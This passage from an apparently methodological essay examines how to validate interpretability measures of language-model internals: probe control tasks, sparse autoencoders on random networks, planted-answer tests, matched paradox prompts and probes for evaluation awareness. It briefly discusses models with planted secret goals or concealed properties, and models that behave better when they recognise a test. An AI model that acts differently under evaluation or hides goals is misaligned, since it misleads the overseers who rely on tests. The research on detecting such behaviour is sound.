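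A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated rules, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Anyone looking at the real task alone would have thought the two probes equally informative. The same applies to comparisons between layers, as these results for the linear probe show:

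| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On the real task, a probe on the second layer scores just 0.3 points higher than one on the untrained layer. But the identity of each word is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to get its accuracy from something else. Hewitt and Liang took this as evidence that the layer represents parts of speech, despite the small gain. Failing to beat a random network is therefore poor evidence that a trained one lacks the information, since probes on the two can reach the same score using different information.

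Control tasks have their own problems. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has a single tag in the control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), probing a model by prompting it was the least selective method compared, scoring 74.48% on the control task, although other evidence in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that a network's activations cannot help with random labels, when they can if they make words easy to tell apart. Low selectivity may therefore be due to the network as much as the probe.

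### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one concept, which would give them thousands of candidate measures of internal states. To grade a dictionary, they often have a language model describe each direction from texts that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict which marked tokens activated the direction, and the AUROC of these predictions is the direction's interpretability score.

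Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each. In the first version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the learned embeddings. The third was the network before training. As a control, they also kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

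In the larger models, the randomised versions, which had random layers but consistent word vectors, scored about as well as the trained one. The control with fresh vectors kept the trained layers but had no consistent word vectors, and it scored near chance. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on whether the network can recognise individual words. In an untrained network, for example, one direction responded to the word "trainers", a pattern that is easy to describe and requires no learning.

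Heap and colleagues measured how widely each SAE direction's activity spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased through the layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised networks, directions stayed tied to one or a few tokens, so Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The interpretability score separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, and earlier work found that it separated them well in one-layer models. A score can therefore pass a null control on a small model and fail it on a large one.

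In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models but randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), freezing either its dictionary or the patterns that determine when each direction is active. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted edits to a model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. However, one baseline was only partly random, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. That leaves room for a component of 0.6 in a new direction, which is large given that random directions in that model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. This baseline could therefore still learn a lot, so the fully frozen ones are a cleaner test.

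### Turning a null control into a number

A researcher can express a result relative to its null control as a z-score:

z = (score − mean null score) / (standard deviation of null scores)

Suppose the laboratory that found a d of 0.8 for self-reflection feeds the same forty responses into five randomised copies of its model, and computes d each time from the participation ratios. It gets 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. These are all well above zero, perhaps because the reflective responses are shorter. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so

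z = (0.80 − 0.55)/0.11 ≈ 2.2

More than two thirds of the original effect appears in networks that cannot reflect on anything. The remaining 0.25 is about twice the spread of the null scores, which is suggestive, but five draws give only a rough estimate of that spread. The counting formula gives a p-value of 1/6, or about 0.17. The z-score also doesn't account for variation between sets of prompts, because all six networks processed the same forty responses. A new set of prompts might change the 0.25 considerably, so the laboratory still needs a confidence interval for it.

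Dividing by a very small spread can produce absurd results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares a model's internal features before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers, and judges the change against the normal variation between runs. An earlier draft reported a z of −30.7 for one similarity measure. The researchers had recorded similarities to four decimal places, and the 15 null values were all 0.9989, 0.9990 or 0.9991, with a standard deviation of 0.000046. This was smaller than the rounding step of 0.0001, so they withdrew the figure. For another measure, the null values had a standard deviation 16 times the rounding step, and the researchers kept the z of −15.9.

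Even a sound z-score measures how clearly a result stands out from the null, and is a poor guide to how large the effect is. In the geography test, Pythia's embeddings scored 100 standard deviations above guessing but accounted for about 12% of the variation in the places' coordinates.

### Why beating a random network is a low bar

A trained network represents topic, grammar, tone and many other things far better than a random one, so a measure that picks up any of them will score higher on the trained network. For example, Al Zami and colleagues studied lies about hazardous topics, most of which could be identified by their denials of knowledge. A probe that had only learned to recognise such denials would probably score much better on a trained network than on a random one, and so would pass this test as a "lie detector".

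So a pass supports the claim that the measure depends on something the network learned, but doesn't show what that something is. Méloux and colleagues call correcting dead-salmon errors "a very low bar" and think the deeper problem is whether the data can single out one explanation.

A more demanding null control keeps the signal that one rival explanation relies on and removes all others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will enable the model to answer correctly without that reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the result.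 All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. This means position can't fully explain the probes' scores, but ruling out another explanation, such as the difficulty of the question, would take another control.

### Networks with a planted answer

A measure that never detects anything would give no false positives on random networks. To test whether a measure can detect a state that is present, researchers need networks in which they have deliberately created that state.

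The simplest test uses artificial activations. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE, set each to the correct dictionary size and number of active directions, and checked how many of the original directions it recovered. When all directions were equally common, three of the four types reproduced about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the directions; one found only three. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. All four still reproduced about 71% of the variance, so the reconstruction score did not reveal how many directions each had missed.

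The result of a planted test depends heavily on its difficulty. Heap and colleagues planted 512 directions in 256 dimensions, or two per dimension, and their SAEs recovered them almost perfectly at the right settings. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 directions per dimension and point out that earlier studies had typically used the easier ratio. SAEs for real language models usually have dictionaries at least 32 times as large as the layer, but nobody knows how many directions those layers use. Some of the misses in the harder test are also understandable, because the rarest planted directions appeared about three times in a million data points, and the random, independent arrangement of the planted directions may be harder to untangle than the structure of natural language.

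Other planted tests use working networks. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) trained to carry out known algorithms in known components, so researchers can check whether their methods find the right components. For internal states, a laboratory can fine-tune a model to have a hidden property, such as a secret goal or a false belief, and see whether its measure detects it. The comparison model should be fine-tuned the same way on similar text that does not instil the property. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* reports that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's features far more than they differed between repeated runs. A measure that separates a fine-tuned model from the original may therefore be detecting the fine-tuning rather than the property.

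The main objection to planted tests is that they may not resemble natural cases. Researchers can't be sure that a network trained in the ordinary way learned the algorithm they had in mind. They can force it to use a particular algorithm so that they know the answer, but the result may be much tidier than anything that arises by itself. For example, a secret goal planted with a few thousand fine-tuning examples could be stored in one prominent direction, and a probe that finds it could easily miss a goal that developed gradually during training, which might be spread across many directions.

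Defenders can reply that even an unrealistic planted test can expose a bad method. If a measure misses a property that researchers have made unusually prominent, they have little reason to trust it with a subtler one. Researchers can also make the tests gradually harder, by planting more directions, rarer directions, or properties the model has learned to conceal, and record where the measure starts to fail. Some designs partly avoid the dilemma by planting the answer in the data. In the images with several objects, the classifier trained normally, but only one object predicted the label, so a classifier that was accurate on new images must have been using that object. This is harder to arrange for a state like self-reflection, because no behaviour guarantees its presence.

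The reply justifies using planted tests to reject measures more than to approve them. A probe that detects 95% of planted goals is worth trying on natural cases, but that rate is not an estimate of the share of natural goals it would catch.

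## Geometric measures of self-reference and matched prompts

A measure that beats random networks may still be responding to the topic, length or difficulty of the prompts rather than to the state it is named after. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by comparing prompts within matched pairs, which differ only in the feature under study. For example, "This sentence is false" refers to itself, while "That sentence is false" refers to another sentence. The two have the same length and almost the same words, so length and vocabulary are unlikely to explain a difference in the measure between them.

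Matching also reduces noise. Suppose a measure has a standard deviation of σ across prompts, and the two members of a pair have a correlation of r. The differences within pairs then have a standard deviation of

σ × √(2(1 − r))

If scores within matched pairs correlate at r = 0.9, the standard deviation of the paired differences is 0.45σ, where σ is the standard deviation of scores in each group, and 30 pairs estimate the mean difference as precisely as 300 unmatched prompts per group. The main weakness of matching is that even a one-word change can alter more than the researcher intended. Changing "This sentence is false" to "That sentence is false" removes the self-reference but also makes it unclear which sentence is meant, so a difference between the two prompts might reflect vagueness instead of self-reference.

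### What 106 measures of paradox compute

In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) studied how language models process statements whose truth depends on itself. The first version, titled *When Self-Reference Fails to Close* (April 2026), computed 106 measures on models from three families (Gemma 9B, Qwen 8B and two sizes of Llama). Bae compared paradoxes, such as the liar paradox, statements that refer to each other in a circle, and infinite regresses, with ordinary statements, harmless self-reference, and hard reasoning problems that have an answer.

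The central measure was the effective rank of attention. Attention is the step in which a layer mixes information between tokens, and its output is a table of numbers with one row per token. The table's singular values show how strongly it extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each one by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

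Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.6 because one direction dominates. The number of samples (here, tokens) limits effective rank, as it does the participation ratio, so longer prompts can raise it.

Variance kurtosis is the kurtosis, across layers, of the variance of each layer's activations. It is high when a few layers have extreme variances. Other measures track whether small disturbances grow from layer to layer, or how often a signal for "true" against "false" changes sign. Some, such as the number of self-referential words in the prompt or the length of the model's explanation, measure text rather than internal states.

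Effective rank was higher for paradoxes than for ordinary statements in all four models, with a d of 1.28 in Llama 11B, 2.93 in Qwen, 3.02 in Llama 70B and 4.20 in Gemma. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) wrongly cites this increase as a decrease, calling it "attention-rank collapse". Variance kurtosis had a d of 3.52 in Llama 70B but −2.33 in Qwen and −2.78 in Gemma, so a detector that flagged high kurtosis would work on Llama 70B and fail badly on Qwen and Gemma.

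Two of the five hypotheses Bae specified in advance compared paradoxes with nonsense or with complex text without self-reference, and only one of the seven resulting tests was significant. Bae suggested that these reference groups were too conservative because they also raised the measures. That seems too generous to me, because if nonsense raises a measure about as much as a paradox does, the measure isn't specific to paradox.

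### From 281 differences to 42

Four models and 106 measures make 424 combinations, but 27 measures were unavailable for Llama 70B, which leaves 397. Paradoxes differed significantly from harmless self-reference in 281 of them (71%). To correct for multiple tests, Bae controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, at 5%, so no more than about 14 of the 281 should be false alarms. Bae also reported that 43 of the 106 measures replicated in all four models. Only 79 measures were available in all four, so 54% of those that could replicate did.

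On 30 matched pairs that differed in a single word ("this" or "that"), 42 of 387 combinations were significant (11%). The drop from 281 could reflect lower statistical power as well as the removal of confounding differences in wording, because a smaller sample yields fewer significant results even when every effect is real.

Lost power alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 281 differences to 42. In the published figures, 198 of the 281 had an absolute d above 0.8. An unmatched comparison with 30 prompts per group would detect a true d of 0.8 about 86% of the time, or a little under 80% with a moderately stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. By this rough estimate, at least 150 of the differences should have survived a cut to 30 prompts per group. Pairing would probably have increased power further, because prompts that differ in one word should give similar values on most measures.

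The rest of the drop is harder to interpret, because the two analyses asked different questions. The 281 came from comparing paradoxes with harmless self-reference, whereas the matched pairs compared a sentence about itself with the same sentence about something else. Bae could separate the explanations by doing two things:

- reporting d with a confidence interval for every measure on the matched pairs, since a d of 0.1 and an imprecise d of 0.6 both count as "not significant";
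- drawing 30 unmatched prompts per group at random, many times over, for the same contrast as the pairs, and counting how many combinations remain significant.

One comparison in the April version already holds statistical power constant. Paradoxes differed from hard reasoning problems in only 56 of the 397 combinations, with the same group sizes as before. Much of the difference between paradoxes and harmless self-reference may therefore have been due to difficulty.

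In 20 of the 30 pairs, Bae's word-matching rule flagged Qwen's answer to the self-referential prompt as contradictory. The rule looked for affirmative and negative words in the same answer, and a correct explanation of a paradox would often contain both. Bae also tried replacing the output of one layer with that layer's output for the control prompt. In four of the 20 cases, doing this at some layer produced an answer that was no longer flagged, and replacing the first layer's output did so in three. Later layers build on the first, so replacing its output is nearly the same as switching to the control prompt. If the replacement covered every token, and 17 answers were still flagged, the control prompts probably drew many flagged answers too.

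Bae deserves credit for testing three model families, correcting for multiple tests, including matched pairs and publishing the unfavourable counts, without which readers would have seen only the very large effects. Bae also disclosed that the four prompt categories came from exploring earlier data, and that the larger test used the same prompt design and model families, so it was not an independent replication.

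### A second attempt with closer matches

In October 2026 Bae ran a new study, which replaced paradoxes with puzzles that look paradoxical but have a solution. Suppose statement A is "B is true", statement B is "C is false", and statement C is "A is false and B is true". The truth of each statement depends on that of another, but only one of the eight possible combinations is consistent, with A and B true and C false.

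Bae gave each puzzle a "grounded twin" by replacing enough references with their correct values to break every circle. In this example, A and B could each become "the constant TRUE", while C stays as it was. This removes the circularity but keeps the answer and most of the wording. A second control restated the same logic as constraints on bits, without mentioning truth. A third changed the names in the grounded puzzles until the text was about as predictable to the model as the circular version, although for Qwen this worked for only 26 of 144 puzzles. Bae fixed the behavioural tests before collecting any responses to them, though a small pilot had suggested the main hypothesis.

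The main analysis used 56 puzzles, each in two wordings. Models wrongly answered that a circular puzzle had no solution 31 percentage points more often than they did for its grounded twin:

| Model | "No solution", circular | "No solution", grounded | Change in attention rank (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69 of 112 | 5 of 112 | −2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 62 of 112 | 49 of 112 | +1.40 |
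| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 of 112 | 9 of 112 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 of 112 | 1 of 112 | −3.08 |

The effect on answers is convincing, though its size varies from 12 to 57 points. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because models answered "no solution" far less often on the constraint versions, even though those were harder (models solved 18% of them, against 32% of the circular puzzles).

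The attention measure did much worse. Bae predicted that attention would spread over more dimensions for circular puzzles, in line with the April results, but on average it spread over slightly fewer. Attention changed in the predicted direction only in Llama 11B. This was not a direct replication, because the new measure used attention weights from the last 32 tokens of the prompt, and the prompts were solvable puzzles rather than paradoxes. The result still counts against the idea that unresolved circularity in general spreads attention out.

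For another internal measure, Bae fitted a direction to true and false arithmetic statements and used it to read off the answer to each puzzle at the end of the question. The correct answer was 0.31 standard deviations easier to recover from grounded twins than from circular puzzles, and the difference was significant in every model. But when Bae later split the puzzles, the difference was 0.61 for the 27 "one-step" puzzles and 0.03 for the 29 that required truth values to propagate. The measure may therefore mostly reflect how easily a model can read off an answer that is one step away.

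A classifier that combined 15 internal features distinguished circular puzzles from their matched prompts almost perfectly within each model. When Bae tested it on each model after training it on the other three, the AUROC was 0.98 for Llama 70B and 0.96 for Qwen, but 0.32 for Llama 11B and 0.05 for Gemma, where it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Scaling the features differently brought all four AUROCs to between 0.62 and 0.85, but Bae made that change after seeing the results.

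Another useful control is to change the subject matter. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) looks for links between the words a model uses to describe its own processing and measures of its activations, such as how repetitive they are over time. One such link also appeared when the model described ocean waves, electrical systems, crowds, medicine and financial markets, with a correlation of 0.60 over 25 texts. The paper therefore treats that link as a general one between vocabulary and activations, not specific to self-examination.

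### A dynamical index and a "consciousness spectrum"

Some researchers borrow measures or categories from the study of human consciousness. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, treated the activations of a language model like recordings from electrodes on the scalp. They tracked 128 activations while GPT-2-medium wrote 256 tokens, and computed two quantities. The Hurst exponent, H, measures how strongly a signal's fluctuations persist over time, with 0.5 meaning no persistence. Metastability, M, is how much the synchrony between the 128 signals varies over time. They converted H into a score that peaks at 0.7, a typical value for the waking human brain, standardised both quantities across all trials and averaged them:

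Ψ′ = 0.5 × H score (standardised) + 0.5 × M (standardised)

Each of the five conditions had 15 trials. Mean Ψ′ was 0.41 for reasoning prompts and −0.58 for endless-repetition prompts. The same reasoning prompts gave −0.19 when the model chose its words much more randomly, and 0.17 and 0.19 after two kinds of damage to its last four layers. After correction for multiple tests, the reasoning condition differed significantly only from the random one (d = 1.82). For the comparison with repetition, the text gives a d of 0.90, but the published means and standard errors imply about 2.9, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

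In the damage conditions, Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23 but recorded activations from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, which come earlier. The damage can affect those blocks only by changing the words the model writes, which become its next input. If the damaged and intact models had processed the same text, the recorded activations would have been identical. Any effect of damage on the index Ψ′ therefore came from differences in the text, and the same may be true of the other conditions.

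Ugail and Howard acknowledge that their conditions also differ in vocabulary, predictability and repetitiveness, and they recommend controls matched for the randomness of the output. They also warn about repeated prompts. Drawing 15 trials at random from ten prompts gives about eight different prompts on average, so the trials are not independent. The label "structured reasoning" for the first condition is also questionable, because OpenAI never trained GPT-2 to follow instructions, and a request for a proof may well have produced no reasoning. Ugail and Howard state that Ψ′ does not measure consciousness. They standardised it across these 75 trials, so it has no absolute scale, and adding a sixth condition would change every score.

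*A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (Zhao, 2026) studied four embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector. Zhao defined seven tiers from "Collapse" to "Unity", drawing on contemplative traditions and psychology, then wrote short sentences for each tier and scored the sentences from −5 (despair, fear) to +5 (clarity, compassion). A linear probe predicted 64% to 78% of the variance in the scores. Removing the probe's direction from the vectors lowered this by 11 to 15 percentage points, whereas removing directions fitted to shuffled scores made almost no difference.

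The shuffled scores are a sound control against chance, but they can't rule out the simpler explanation that the results reflect sentiment. Sentences about despair are negative, sentences about compassion are positive, and embedding models represent sentiment well. To rule this out, Zhao would need sentences from different tiers with equally positive wording, or a comparison with a plain sentiment score.

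Zhao also linked each sentence to its nearest neighbours and simulated walks from low tiers to high ones. With 30 neighbours per sentence in one model, every walk ended in Unity. However, this was to be expected, because the rule for these walks rewarded steps towards higher predicted scores and excluded steps that lowered the score by more than a small tolerance. A second kind of walk ignored the scores and moved to the most similar unvisited sentence, but it stopped as soon as it reached Unity, which also favours that ending. The links themselves are better evidence of an ordering. In the same model, 70% joined sentences in the same or adjacent tiers, compared with about 39% for random links between seven tiers of equal size. Zhao treats the tiers as a working hypothesis and does not claim that the models have experiences. The study concerns how models represent sentences about certain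 states, not whether a model is ever in those states.

### Measures from neuroscience in artificial agents

A measure that tracks consciousness in people might behave differently in a machine. Phua (2025, *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*) built small agents with mechanisms that theories of consciousness describe, then removed the mechanisms one at a time. Phua trained up to 20 copies of each agent from different random starting points and counted each copy as one observation, which avoids pseudoreplication.

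One agent had a self-model, a component that monitors its other internal states. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in it. As these theories predict, removing the self-model left the agent's task performance largely intact but destroyed its ability to judge when it was right. Phua compares this to blindsight, in which people respond correctly to things they report not seeing. But the result partly follows from the design, because the agent's confidence output drew on the self-model.

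Another agent had a global workspace, a shared memory of four slots that passes information to the rest of the system. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to this kind of broadcasting. Removing the workspace made the markers of shared information collapse, as the theory predicts. The effect of shrinking it is less clear, since Phua describes a gradual decline in the abstract but similar results at every size above zero in the introduction. The workspace also amplified internal noise and made the agent fragile, contrary to the idea that broadcasting makes a system robust. The agent with both a workspace and a self-model withstood the same noise even with the self-model switched off, so Phua did not attribute this resilience to the self-model.

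The measure taken most directly from neuroscience was a version of the perturbational complexity index. In people, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how hard the electrical response is to compress. The response is more complex in conscious states than in deep sleep or anaesthesia. Phua disturbed the agents in a similar way and found that the workspace agent's response was less complex than those of simpler agents, although a more tightly integrated system might be expected to score higher. A workspace makes many parts of the agent depend on the same few numbers, so their activity is redundant and easy to compress. Unstructured failure, however, can raise the score.

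This result undermines the assumption that a high value of the index means the same thing in an engineered system as in a brain. The same doubt applies to Ψ′, whose preferred value of H comes from recordings of people who are awake. The result does not refute integrated information theory, the theory most closely associated with the index, because Phua did not compute the theory's own quantity, and a workspace is a mechanism from a different theory. Phua's agents are tiny compared with language models, so the reversal may not occur in language models, and researchers would have to establish separately which way the index moves in them.

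## How much of a probe's score comes from the wording of the prompt

Even when researchers match their prompts closely, a differently worded pair for the same state might give a different score. The best evidence on how much wording matters comes from studies of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use, which would make the result misleading. Asking the model whether it is being tested could itself reveal the test, so several groups have looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the model's activations.

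### One method, two trends

The method comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, who applied it to Llama-3.3-70B. One of their questions asks the model whether it is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and offers "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". The steps are:

1. Give the model each question twice, once followed by each answer, and record the activations at the answer.
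2. At every layer, use the difference between the two answers' mean activations, scaled to length 1, as the direction.
3. Take 400 new prompts, half labelled as testing and half as deployment (ordinary use). Project the activation of every token onto the direction and average over the tokens, which gives one score per prompt.
4. Compute the AUROC at every layer and report the best one.

The 400 prompts come from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.816 on them with their preferred set of questions. They chose the layer using the same prompts, so the figure is probably a little too high.

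Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported how far the best AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so 0.3 counts the same as 0.7. This distance rose with model size (correlation +0.60), and they described the rise as a power law that could be used to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models.

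Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such law in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as size increased in three Gemma 2 models, and went up and down in six Qwen 2.5 models. Across all 11, the published AUROCs correlate at about −0.55 with the logarithm of size.

Both correlations are imprecise. The standard 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.13 to 0.85 for the 15 models and −0.86 to 0.07 for Manek's 11. Without the smallest Llama and the largest Gemma, Manek's correlation shrinks to about −0.20. Manek's results are therefore good evidence against a universal law, which is how Manek presents them, but weak evidence that larger models score lower.

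### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

The method needs some prompts that suggest a test and others that suggest ordinary use, but it doesn't specify which prompts to use. Noël (2026) measured the effect of this choice in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Noël wrote six framings that describe a test, such as a monitored safety trial or a leaderboard, and six that describe ordinary use, such as a private chat, and put each one around the same tasks. Pairing every test framing with every ordinary one gave 36 directions per model, which Noël scored on the same 400 prompts as the earlier studies.

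The main analysis used four Qwen2.5 models. The table shows three of the 36 pairs. All three use the same test framing, a trial watched by an oversight team. Each score is how far the best AUROC is from 0.5.

| Framing for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
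| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across the 36 pairs, the correlation with model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. A researcher who had written only one of these pairs could have reported that awareness increases, decreases or stays the same as models get larger.

A range that wide can arise by chance. If the scores of four models follow a bell curve and have nothing to do with size, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, and the highest of 36 independent ones will average about 0.95. Noël therefore needed to show that the slopes were not just noise. Noël split the scoring prompts into random halves twenty times and computed each pair's slope on both halves. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776, which implies about 0.874 for the full set of prompts. So each pair of framings gives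 these four models a repeatable pattern of scores, but that pattern may have nothing to do with size, because any four stable scores will slope one way or the other.

The directions also depend on the framing. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but with different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37. Random directions in models this wide would typically have a similarity below 0.05, so directions from different pairs still have something in common. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all framings, 40% to the test framing and 32% to the ordinary one.

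The figure of 0.9995 partly follows from the design. Both sets of prompts contain the same tasks, so subtracting one mean from the other removes most of what the tasks contribute and leaves mainly the framing. The direction computed from a single task had a similarity of 0.9925 to the one computed from all the tasks. In the question set that Manek used, where each item has its own wording, the same test gave only 0.138.

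### Stimuli as a sample

Psychologists have long known about a version of this problem. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psycholinguist Herbert Clark criticised studies that tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistics accounted for chance variation in which people were sampled, but not in which words were. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny raise the same issue for measures of implicit attitudes, which use photographs of particular people to represent whole groups.

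Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, showed how much a result can depend on the particular stimuli used. They reanalysed scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 faces and three simple shapes. The standard analysis found a stronger response to faces in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, with a z-score of 26. When they treated the faces and shapes as samples, as well as the people, the z-score dropped to 2.8. The z-score for the difference between angry and fearful faces, with ten of each, dropped from 3.3 to 0.7. Scanning another thousand people would have measured the response to those 20 faces more precisely but revealed nothing about other faces. In a task that drew on more than 7,000 arithmetic problems, the same correction lowered the scores by only 4%.

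A study of evaluation awareness that uses one pair of framings and 400 scoring prompts is like a brain study that shows the same face to 400 participants. In both cases, the large sample doesn't show whether the result would hold for other framings or faces.

Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, estimates how much each such choice contributes to a score. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, explains it with an invented writing test, in which each person writes on several topics and several raters grade every essay. True differences in ability have a variance of 0.25. Some people do better on some topics than on others, which adds a variance of 0.15. Raters also disagree about which people are better (0.04), and 0.12 is left over. With three topics and two raters, the error in ranking people is

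0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09

and the reliability, the share of variance in people's average scores that reflects ability, is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. If the examiner cares only about those three topics, being good at them counts as part of the ability, and the reliability rises to 0.88. The data haven't changed, but the claim has become narrower. Clark's fallacy amounts to computing the 0.88 and then making the broader claim.

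*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data to apply the theory to language models that grade written requests. Repeated grades from one model with one prompt had an agreement of 0.93, but the reliability of a single grade across prompts and models was 0.74. Five repeats raised that reliability only to 0.78, while four grades spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

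### Why more framings help and more items do not

In Noël's study, the models take the place of the people, and the framings and scoring items take the place of the topics and raters. For k pairs of framings and n blocks of items, the reliability of a ranking of models is

reliability = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mf)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(res)/(kn)]

Here σ²(m) is the variance between models after averaging over everything else, σ²(mf) measures how far different framings favour different models, σ²(mi) does the same for items, and σ²(res) is the remaining variance. The effect of a framing that raises every model's score equally is left out because it doesn't change the models' ranking.

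Noël found that the model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and that σ²(mf) was 13.4 times σ²(mi). If σ²(m) is set to 1, the published coefficients imply values of roughly 46 for σ²(mf), 3.4 for σ²(mi) and 4 for σ²(res). Then:

| Pairs of framings (k) | Item blocks (n) | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/(1 + 46 + 3.4 + 4) | 0.018 |
| 1 | 100 | 1/(1 + 46 + 0.03 + 0.04) | 0.021 |
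| 9 | 4 | 1/(1 + 5.1 + 0.85 + 0.11) | 0.14 |
| 36 | 4 | 1/(1 + 1.3 + 0.85 + 0.03) | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 1/(1 + 0.85) | 0.54 |

Using a hundred times as many items barely changes the reliability, because only a larger k reduces the 46. For all 36 pairs, Noël's fuller calculation gives 0.257 instead of 0.32, because the pairs reuse the same twelve texts and so are not independent.

Noël estimates that reaching the conventional target of 0.80 takes about nine framings, assuming that models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Manek's AUROCs for these four models range over 0.102, but their averages over Noël's framings range over only 0.023. A range 4.4 times as wide means about 20 times the variance, and with σ²(m) at 20 the rounded figures above give 11 framings, close to Noël's nine. With the measured σ²(m), even unlimited framings reach only 0.54 on four blocks, and by the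 same formula reaching 0.80 would take something like 280 framings and 40 blocks.

Noël calls this a charitable reading, and it may be too charitable. The published range comes from a single set of questions. If Noël is right about how scores behave, much of that range reflects which models happened to do well on those questions, so it overstates the real differences between models. When Noël's calculation allows for the reuse of texts, the number of test framings required is 56. But for OLMo-2, a later set of models, the number was ten, calculated from variances measured on those models without any borrowed assumption. Nine is therefore best treated as a rough minimum.

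Some studies that question models directly already vary the wording. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark in which a model judges whether a transcript comes from a test, averages the answers to 20 differently worded questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study to find the largest source of variation before deciding what further data to collect.

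### What the scoring prompts can show

Reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated grades, and because all three models shared it, it was treated as signal under the theory. The prompts used to score evaluation awareness could lead to a similar mistake, because those labelled "testing" are multiple-choice questions written for a benchmark, while those labelled "deployment" are real user requests.

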